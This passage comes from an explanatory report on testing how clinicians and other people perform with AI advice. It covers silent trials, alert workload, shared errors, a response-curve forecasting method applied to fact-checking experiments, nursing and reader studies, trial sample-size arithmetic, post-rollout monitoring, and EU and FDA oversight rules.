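Hiding the output keeps the AI from influencing that standard. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a widely used model from the software company Epic at four American health systems after its alerts had gone live. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one. Sepsis rates didn't change after the launch, which suggests that any distortion was small. Wong and colleagues say silent testing would have been ideal but wasn't possible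 because the hospitals relied on the alerts for care.

### Counting alerts as staff would receive them

*Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke University's innovation institute judges a model partly by the number of alerts per shift and the time each one takes to evaluate. Evaluators can get the first number from a silent trial by looking up who was responsible for the patient when each stored alert would have appeared, then counting the alerts for each person on each shift.

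Even if the average number of alerts per nurse is low, some nurses may get many more. Suppose a ward has six nurses on each of three daily shifts, and the AI would have raised 1,080 alerts in 30 days. That averages two per nurse per shift, or 20 minutes of work if each alert takes ten. But Wong and colleagues found that alerts cluster just after patients are admitted. If half of the 1,080 would have gone to the two nurses who admit patients in the evening, each would have had nine alerts a shift, or an hour and a half of work.

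The count also has to apply the rule the hospital will use to mute repeated alerts. Muting cuts the workload, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that it reduced the AUC of the same Epic model to 0.53 at one health system. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alert, which muted the subsequent alerts that would have been useful.

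The time window matters just as much. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues counted 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, but four to eight for each one followed by sepsis at any point in the hospital stay. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four health systems, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts.

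Stored timestamps also help to show whether staff would have noticed the problem without the alert. Wong and colleagues compared the time of each correct alert with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The model's median lead time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. None of these counts measures alert fatigue, because they don't include how staff responded to the alerts.

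### Finding errors that people and the AI share

With both sets of judgments, a hospital can sort the cases by who was right. In the scan example from the start, the radiologist was wrong on 200 of 1,000 scans, the AI on 100, and both on 20. That is exactly the overlap to expect if their errors are unrelated, because 10% of 200 is 20. A different AI with the same accuracy could share far more of the radiologist's errors:

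| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 120 |
| Only the radiologist right | 80 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Most that a perfect choice between them could get right | 980 | 920 |

A correlation expresses the overlap as one number. If *a* is the person's error rate and *b* the AI's, then

**correlation = (share both wrong − a × b) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))**

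The second column gives (0.02 − 0.02) / 0.12 = 0, and the third gives (0.08 − 0.02) / 0.12 = 0.5. It's best to calculate this separately for true cases and non-cases, because if one kind is harder for both the person and the AI, their errors will look related even when they aren't related within either kind.

For numerical estimates, the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's can also be used to calculate the overlap share λ from the river model. In that model, the errors in the forecaster's four-gauge average and the AI's five-gauge average have a correlation of 0.89. Multiplying that by the AI's typical error (0.45 metres) and dividing by the forecaster's (0.50 metres) gives the true share of 0.8. In real data, two judgments can also be wrong together because a case is hard, so the result is better read as a warning about double counting than as a precise measurement.

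The hospital should check what the 80 scans that only the radiologist got right have in common. If most are scans of children, it can tell its radiologists to trust their own judgment on children's scans. If the scans have nothing visible in common, radiologists won't know when to overrule the AI. Searching through enough subgroups can turn up a pattern by chance, so any pattern needs to be checked on a second batch of cases.

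But a silent trial would give the same counts for Radiologists A, B and C, who differ only in how they respond to the advice.

### A curve for how people respond

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose measuring that response directly. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x decides correctly. Following the AI means answering yes when x is above 50% and no when it is below, which is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The person should decide where V(x) is higher than this, and the AI should decide where it is lower.

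Suppose the AI shows 80% for 100 statements, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. If people who see that figure accept 62 of the true statements and reject 13 of the false ones, they are right on 75, so V(0.8) = 0.75. Following the AI would make them right on 80. They do worse because they reject 18 true statements and only 13 false ones.

Suppose also that V(0.5) = 0.62 and V(0.65) = 0.67, and that the AI gives 80% to half of all statements and 50% to the other half. These values are enough to forecast four designs:

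| Design | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | (80 + 50) / 2 = 65% |
| People decide and see no AI output | 67% |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | (75 + 62) / 2 = 68.5% |
| The AI decides at 80%, people decide at 50% | (80 + 62) / 2 = 71% |

The second row uses V(0.65) because people who see no AI output know only that 65% of statements are true. In this method, showing them no output is the same as showing them 65% every time.

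Researchers first have to measure V in an experiment where people see the advice but no real decision is at stake. They can't measure it in a silent trial, because nobody making decisions sees the advice. Once they have V, they can forecast the effect of designs that nobody has tried.

### Five forecasts about fact-checking

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web, and earned money for accuracy. They also saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which it produced without web access. People were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had followed GPT-4o. But V was lower than the AI's accuracy whenever GPT-4o's probability was under 33% or over 69%. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of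 the time.

The researchers used this curve to forecast how people would do under different designs. In September they tested five designs on 2,000 new people:

| Design | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
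| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Every forecast was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, and the best design was the one they had predicted. (The second row is a milder test, because its forecast is just the July score for the same design.)

The forecasts were less accurate about the *effect* of showing people the AI's probability, which is what most buyers want to know. The forecast gain was 6.2 points and the actual gain was about 3.5, because the forecasts were too low for people without AI and too high for people with it. An error of that size wouldn't matter much here, but if the forecast gain were two points, the actual effect could be a small harm.

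When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the time saved came from automation. People spent an average of 20 seconds per statement when they saw the probability and 16 when they didn't, counting automated statements as zero seconds, compared with 48 when they judged everything without AI. People still contributed something, because the best design beat GPT-4o alone by 1.6 points.

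People who saw the AI's probability on every statement put in only slightly less effort than people without AI. They spent 8% less time and used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. The drop was larger when the AI was confident, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort barely changed the quality of people's own evidence. People's overconfidence hurt accuracy more. In the July experiment, 29% of the statements that people called certainly false were true. Correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 points for correcting people's neglect of the AI.

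### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol

If V describes people and not a particular AI, researchers can also use it to forecast what happens when the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with the V they had measured in 2024. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4%. They forecast that people who saw Sol's probabilities and then decided for themselves would be right on 83.0%, much better than people alone but 3.4 points below Sol alone. With GPT-4o, the same design had slightly outperformed the AI alone.

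In the best design, people would still decide 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But they would add 0.4 points over full automation, down from 2.3.

Even 0.4 may be too high. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that in 12 of them the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous. If that share held for all of Sol's apparent errors, its real error rate would be about 5%, not 13.6%. Nobody has yet shown Sol's probabilities to fact-checkers, so the projection assumes that people would respond to a 90% from Sol as they did to a 90% from GPT-4o.

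### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that V(x) is the same whatever else the AI shows or hides. This assumption fails if the person and the AI have exactly the same information. When the AI's real confidence is 50%, so is the person's, and the person will be right half the time. But suppose the AI is certain about every case, half of which are true, and the designer shows 50% for all of them. The person is also certain, and is always right. The screen shows 50% in both situations, but V would have to be 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second.

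So it makes sense to measure the overlap before trusting the forecast. Among fact-checkers working without AI, the correlation with GPT-4o's probabilities was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Even this small overlap may explain the forecast that was 1.6 points too low, since people also found the statements GPT-4o was confident about somewhat easier. Radiologists who look at the same image as the AI probably share more of its errors, and nobody has tested the method on them.

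When the AI showed one of three levels, people were right 73% of the time at the lowest level and 78% at the highest. V's forecasts were 73% and 79%. A forecast based on how unaided people did on the same statements was less accurate, at 61% and 74%, because it didn't account for how the advice would change people's answers.

The AI's probabilities must also be calibrated. If it gives statements an 80% chance of being true but only 70% of them are, automating those decisions gives 70% accuracy, when people might have managed 75%. A silent trial with enough local cases lets developers correct the probabilities before anyone sees them. Deliberately exaggerating the probabilities is risky, even though it helped in the experiments on paintings and sarcasm. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggeration would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people never noticed it. Once people learned what the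 inflated numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% from unexaggerated probabilities.

Finally, the forecast assumes that people's behaviour stays the same. The same design scored 1.2 points lower in September than in July, which is more than chance would easily explain, although the two V curves didn't differ significantly. Both experiments were single sessions. The method also treats each case separately, so it assumes that a person's care over a doubtful statement doesn't depend on how many confident ones came before it. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Wharton operations professor Gérard Cachon argues, in line with the recruiter model, that better AI makes careful inspection more expensive to motivate. If he's right, a V measured with GPT-4o will overstate how well people check Sol.

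### Which of the six failures these methods can reveal

| Failure | Silent trial | Experiment that measures V |
|---|---|---|
| People weigh the advice badly | Shows the room for gain and the shared errors | Yes, on average |
| Effort or skill declines | No | Effort within a session, but not lost skill |
| Alerts use up attention | Counts the alerts, but not the response | No |
| Correct findings lead to worse outcomes | Partly, with long follow-up | Only if V measures outcomes instead of right answers |
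| Predictions change what they predict | No, but it supplies a baseline | No |
| The rest of the work changes | Partly, by simulation | No |

Because the AI's flags are hidden in a silent trial, follow-up shows what happens to patients when nobody acts on them. Suppose the AI flags 60 women whose mammograms the radiologists have cleared, and nine of them develop symptoms of breast cancer within two years. Those nine might have gained from an earlier diagnosis. The other 51 could have had false alarms, slow-growing cancers or harmless ones, and without biopsies nobody can tell which. The hospital also has to decide before the trial when a hidden flag is urgent enough to disclose.

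*AI as an intervention* recommends *off-policy evaluation* alongside silent trials. The method uses past records to estimate how outcomes would have differed under another treatment rule, and it needs similar patients who received different treatments.

When predictions may change outcomes, the silent trial measures their accuracy before anyone acts on them. The test for harmful self-fulfilling predictions depends on whether the AUC later rose or fell, so a hospital can't run it without this baseline.

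A hospital can use stored arrival times to simulate a reordered queue and see who would have waited longer. To simulate removing a second check, it needs to record everything that the check catches. In the pharmacist example, a silent trial that recorded only wrong doses would have favoured the AI, and the hospital would not have learned about the 160 other errors the pharmacist used to catch until after the pharmacist had gone.

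## Testing people and AI together before full deployment

A silent trial shows how often an AI is right at a particular hospital. To find out what its advice does to decisions, someone has to show it to people, first where mistakes can't hurt anyone and later where they can. Here are the main tests, from least to most realistic:

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases, some with wrong advice | People following wrong advice or rejecting right advice | How often the AI will be wrong in use, and everything outside the single decision |
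| Reader study, in which the same people work with and without the AI | Poor weighing of advice, reduced effort, extra time per case | Interruptions, lost skill, what happens to patients |
| Limited randomised rollout | Effects on patients from any cause, if they are large and appear soon | Rare or late harm, and effects that spread to the comparison group |
| Monitoring | Later changes in the AI, the patients or how staff use the advice | Harm present from the start, unless some cases still go without the AI |

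Each test needs two comparisons. Suppose a team gets 86% of cases right:

| Person alone | AI alone | Outcome for the team |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | Synergy |
| 80% | 90% | Augmentation, with a shortfall of 4 points |
| 90% | 84% | Harm of 4 points |
| 90% | 94% | Harm of 4 points, with a shortfall of 8 |

A tester needs the unaided group to tell the first row from the third, and the AI-alone result to tell the first from the second. The AI-alone result is easy to get, because the tester only has to score the AI's stored answers on the same cases. Testing an unaided group takes more work, but old records are a poor substitute because patients change and staff who have used an AI may have lost some skill.

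Asking the AI group for a first answer before showing them the advice is no substitute either, because people may not try as hard when they know help is coming, as the nephrology trial suggested.

### The nursing experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested how people respond as an AI's predictions go from very good to very bad. Their participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient on a ten-point scale. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who later had an emergency and low ratings to the others.

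Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied whether participants also saw the AI's predicted percentage chance of an emergency, its annotations pointing out relevant data, both or neither.

The researchers report in an article for AI Frontiers that participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other patients with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that participants could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the patients who were safe than about the emergencies.

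Some of the worst results came on cases that the nurses had found easy without AI. The algorithm did badly on those cases, so its strengths and the nurses' seemed complementary, but its misleading predictions cancelled out the nurses' advantage.

When participants could also see the prediction, the annotations made little difference, even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo attributes this to the display, which showed the prediction as a solid red bar. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably recognise when the prediction was wrong. The researchers don't think participants were lazy or had consciously handed over the decision.

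The size of the losses may not carry over to a real ward, where a worried nurse can go and look at the patient. The participants were also mostly students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment with written AI explanations in which physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while laypeople's fell. But Morey and colleagues point to other studies in which years of experience did not reliably predict who would recover from an AI's mistakes. A hospital therefore has to test the people who will use the system.

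### Testing good, mediocre and bad predictions

According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), Morey and colleagues draw two minimum requirements from the experiment. Evaluators should test people and the AI together, and do so across the full range of the AI's performance, from strong to weak.

They argue that the second requirement is needed because an average can hide rare but severe failures. If an AI is misleading in one case out of 50, a test with 50 typical cases contains about one such case, too few to show how people respond. Evaluators therefore have to seek out cases where the AI performs badly or write wrong advice themselves. They can then measure results separately for each level of AI performance and weight them by how often each level occurs in practice.

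Suppose a test finds that advice adds 5 points of accuracy when the AI is strong, costs 2 when it is mediocre and costs 40 when it is poor. A silent trial then shows how often each occurs at two hospitals:

| | Strong | Mediocre | Poor | Forecast change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 80% of cases | 15% | 5% | +1.7 points |
| Second hospital | 70% of cases | 15% | 15% | −2.8 points |

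The staff respond in the same way at both hospitals, but the advice helps at one and does harm at the other.

With only two levels, right and wrong, the calculation gives a break-even point. If right advice adds g points of accuracy, wrong advice costs l points and the AI is right in a share p of cases, the advice helps on average when

**p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l / (g + l)**

If right advice raises a team's score by 5 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40, the AI must be right more than 40/45, or about 89%, of the time to help on average. An AI that is right 95% of the time would raise the score by an average of 2.75 points, and one that is right 80% of the time would lower it by an average of 4.

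Wrong AI advice often does more harm than correct advice does good, because skilled people already get most cases right alone. Correct advice can help only with the few cases they would have got wrong, while wrong advice can cause mistakes in all the others.

In the Columbia experiment, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% with right explanations and fell by about 21% with wrong ones. If those are percentage points, the AI must be right more than 62% of the time to help on average. The nursing figures give a break-even point between 59% and 69%, under the simplifying assumption that every prediction is either one of the best or one of the worst. Those are low thresholds for a modern system, so even the alarming nursing results are compatible with an AI that helps on average.

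The break-even point rises when the errors caused by wrong advice do more damage than the errors that right advice prevents. If they do five times as much damage, the 40 points count as 200, and the AI must be right more than 97.6% of the time.

People can also gain nothing from correct advice. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior medical students less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation. If correct explanations truly had no benefit, giving students AI explanations would lower their accuracy on average unless the explanations were always correct.

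### Why planted errors can make people wary

These forecasts assume that people treat a wrong answer in the test as they would at work. But at work they might see one error a month, while participants in a test where half the advice is wrong soon notice and start checking everything.

Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 40 points in the test but by 60 at work, where people are less alert. An AI that is right 90% of the time would pass the test with a forecast gain of half a point, but would lower accuracy by 1.5 points at work. Wary participants can also reject more of the right advice, so the test may understate the gain from right advice as well as the loss from wrong advice.

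A test with a realistic error rate avoids this problem but needs many more people. If each participant judges 40 cases and half the advice is wrong, 20 participants provide 400 responses to wrong advice. If only one in 20 pieces of advice is wrong, getting 400 such responses takes 200 participants. Most of the Ohio State group's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants.

A check that takes fewer resources is to analyze separately how each participant responds to the first wrong answer they see, before they have much reason to suspect errors. Researchers can also show different groups AI advice with different error rates and measure how quickly people become less alert as errors get rarer.

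The kind of error planted in a test matters as well as the number. Invented mistakes may be easier to spot than the AI's real ones, so it's better to use wrong answers the AI gave in a silent trial. Planted errors belong only in simulations, because a participant who missed one on a live ward could injure a patient.

### Reader studies

In a reader study, the same people judge cases with and without the AI, and the AI makes the mistakes it would normally make. The name comes from radiology, but the design works for any job that involves judging separate cases.

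In the simplest test, people give an answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the case twice rather than from the advice, as in the study of orthopaedic doctors. A *crossover* design avoids this problem. Half the participants start with the AI and half without it, and they swap after a break of several weeks, long enough to forget the cases.

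Comparing each person's performance with and without the AI removes differences in skill between people, so the study needs far fewer participants. Suppose readers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, but the change in each reader's accuracy with the AI has a standard deviation of only 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 3 points, a researcher would need about 112 readers in each of two separate groups, but only about 14 in total (in practice a few more) in a crossover study. The study still needs many cases, or the result may apply only to the scans the researcher picked.

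Reader studies are good at detecting when people give AI advice too much or too little weight. They can also show whether people spend less time on cases when the AI is on, and whether they cut that time from the cases that need it most.

These tests are less realistic in how often the condition appears. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists who used AI found about six cancers per 1,000 women, so at that rate a reader would have to read nearly 8,000 mammograms to see 50 cancers. Researchers therefore add extra cancers, and readers who expect cancer in a third of scans may respond to a warning differently from readers who rarely see one. The readers also know that someone is grading them and that their answers won't affect a patient's care or lead to a lawsuit.

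### A limited randomised rollout

Only a trial with real patients can show whether AI advice changes who recovers. The hospital randomly assigns patients, clinicians or whole sites to have the AI on or off, then compares outcomes. The choice of which to randomise affects what the hospital can learn.

Randomising patients gives the most statistical power, but the same clinicians then treat both groups, so any change the AI causes in how clinicians work affects both. This is called *contamination*. For example, a doctor who learns from the AI to look for a certain sign may look for it in every patient, and one who loses an hour to alerts has less time for every patient. The kidney-injury trial could have missed harm caused by lost time.

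Trials that randomise individual clinicians measure how AI changes their habits and effort. But clinicians talk to one another and share patients, and when the AI reorders a queue, it affects everyone in the department. Trials that randomise whole wards or hospitals also measure these wider effects, along with changes in staffing.

CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital patients, shows why researchers may need to randomise groups rather than individuals. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the system calculates an hourly risk score, partly from how often nurses check on a patient, and shows it to the whole care team. If nurses came to rely on the score and checked less often, they would change the data used to calculate it. In a trial that randomised individual patients on the same ward, this habit would carry over to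 patients without scores, partly hiding the change. CONCERN's evaluators randomised clusters of patients instead.

A stepped rollout, like the ward-by-ward one in the Saudi sepsis trial, suits hospitals that plan to install the system everywhere, but researchers must correct for anything else that changes during the rollout.

### How many patients it takes

Detecting a change in death rates takes a large trial. If p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the AI, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

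**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real) and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a rise from 8% to 10%:

**n = 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.09) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200**

The trial needs about 6,400 patients, and even then it has a one-in-five chance of missing an effect that kills 20 people in every thousand.

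Contamination sharply increases the number of patients a trial needs. If half the harm spreads to the comparison group, that group's death rate is 9% instead of 8%, and the trial needs about 13,500 patients per group.

Randomising whole wards also raises it, because patients on the same ward have similar outcomes and each adds less information. If m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards, the sample must grow by a factor of

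**1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

With 200 patients per ward and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 3, so each group needs about 9,600 patients on 48 wards. Adding patients at the same sites helps less and less, because each site can never provide as much information as 100 independent patients. If the researchers randomise hospitals with the same ρ, they need at least 32 hospitals in each group, far more than most AI developers or hospital chains could recruit.

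A smaller trial can still be useful if it measures something more common than death, such as the time before a patient gets antibiotics. But the researchers then have to assume that the measure tracks how patients fare, and they may be wrong.

### When to stop

Someone has to check the results during the trial, because the AI may be causing deaths. But checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If the AI has no effect, a researcher who checks five times and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level has about a 14% chance of stopping the trial by mistake.

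Researchers usually write a *stopping rule* in advance, and an independent board uses it to decide whether to end the trial early. Under a common rule, the board stops the trial at an early check only if the evidence is very strong, such as a p-value below 0.001. Suppose the AI raises the death rate from 8% to 10%. Halfway through the trial, we would expect 128 deaths without the AI and 160 with it, giving a p-value just under 0.05. The trial would continue under this rule, and the AI would cause about 32 additional deaths in the second half. The board can accept weaker evidence for harm than for benefit, but it then risks abandoning an AI that would have saved lives.

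Deaths shouldn't be the only reason to stop a test. A rule written before the hard-stop alert was tested in Philadelphia could have specified how many delayed treatments were acceptable for each dangerous prescription prevented.

### Harm to a few, and harm that comes later

An AI can help most patients but harm a minority. Suppose it lowers the death rate from 8% to 7.5% for nine-tenths of patients and raises it from 8% to 11% for the rest. The overall death rate falls slightly. In a trial with 3,200 patients per group, about 26 patients in the minority would die without the AI and about 35 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

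Testing many subgroups can produce false positives. If an AI has no effect on anyone, a researcher who tests 20 separate subgroups still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. It's better to name a few subgroups in advance, such as patients for whom the AI made more errors in the silent trial, or hospitals with fewer staff. The kidney-injury trial didn't specify its split by type of hospital in advance.

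Few researchers check whether results differ between subgroups. In a review of prediction models in hospitals, Amusa and colleagues found only a handful of studies that compared results by race, sex or income. Those studies found that the models' calibration drifted and that false-positive rates differed between groups.

A trial that counts deaths within 14 days can't detect slower harms, such as overdiagnosis or a gradual loss of skill among staff. To look for later harm, researchers can follow patients through their medical records for years, provided the control group stays without the AI. To detect lost skill, a hospital can test its staff without the AI before the rollout and at intervals afterwards, and compare their results with those of similar staff who have never used it.

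### Monitoring after the rollout

Monitoring can catch changes that no earlier test could have covered. Amusa and colleagues describe a sepsis alert that a hospital temporarily switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic, after the number of alerts rose by 43%. Counting alerts was enough to detect that problem. Amusa and colleagues also note that few published studies describe any ongoing monitoring.

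To find out whether patients would do better without the AI, the hospital has to keep a random share of cases without it, because counts of alerts, overrides and AI errors don't show this. If it withholds the AI from one patient in ten, it could detect the rise in deaths from 8% to 10% after about 1,640 patients without the AI and 14,800 with it. That is more than twice the total needed with an equal split, but a busy hospital would treat that many patients in the course of normal work. Withholding the AI is fair to patients only while there is real doubt about whether it helps.

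### What regulators require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also names automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effect of requiring developers to make overseers aware of it.

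Awareness may not be enough, since the radiologists who double counted knew the AI had used the same X-ray. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether people catch the system's errors, or whether they decide better with it than without it. Morey and colleagues similarly criticize the article for calling for oversight without addressing how the AI affects the overseer's decisions.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet, either. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a regulation that came into force a few days earlier delayed them, as Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

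In the United States, the main guidance on software that advises clinicians is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This nonbinding document explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. Such software must work from medical information but not analyse medical images or signals, support a professional's judgment rather than replace it, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

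The FDA discusses automation bias under the last of these conditions. It reasons that people over-rely on software more when they have no time to think, so software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. A program that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is therefore a device, while one that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may not count as one. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single article from 2004.

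Participants in the nursing experiment could see the patient's data and the AI's annotations, but they still followed misleading predictions. Being able to review the reasons for a prediction therefore doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. The FDA asks developers to describe the studies that validated their algorithm, and says they may "in some cases" need to test usability. To qualify for the exemption, however, they don't have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the software.

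In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that comes closer to asking for such evidence. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes five ways to confirm benchmark results, in order of rigour: tests on past cases, silent trials, consultations with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies, some of them randomised. The benchmarks could also test for automation bias. But the discussion paper says some devices might not need a prospective study, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it sets no expectations for evidence. The comment period closed on 19 October.

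As of late 2026, neither Article 14 nor the American guidance on decision support requires evidence that a human-AI team does better than a person alone. That could change, since AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In 2025, the agency also asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, with human-AI interaction among the topics (Crowell & Moring, 2025, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

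The discussion paper also suggests that regulators could accept less certainty before a product goes on sale if there is more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review and has lobbied for this approach, argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. But the methods it lists are repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of the AI's output, and watching for drift. All of them check the AI, and none includes patients whose clinicians work without it. An AI that stayed accurate while making its users' decisions worse could pass all of these checks.
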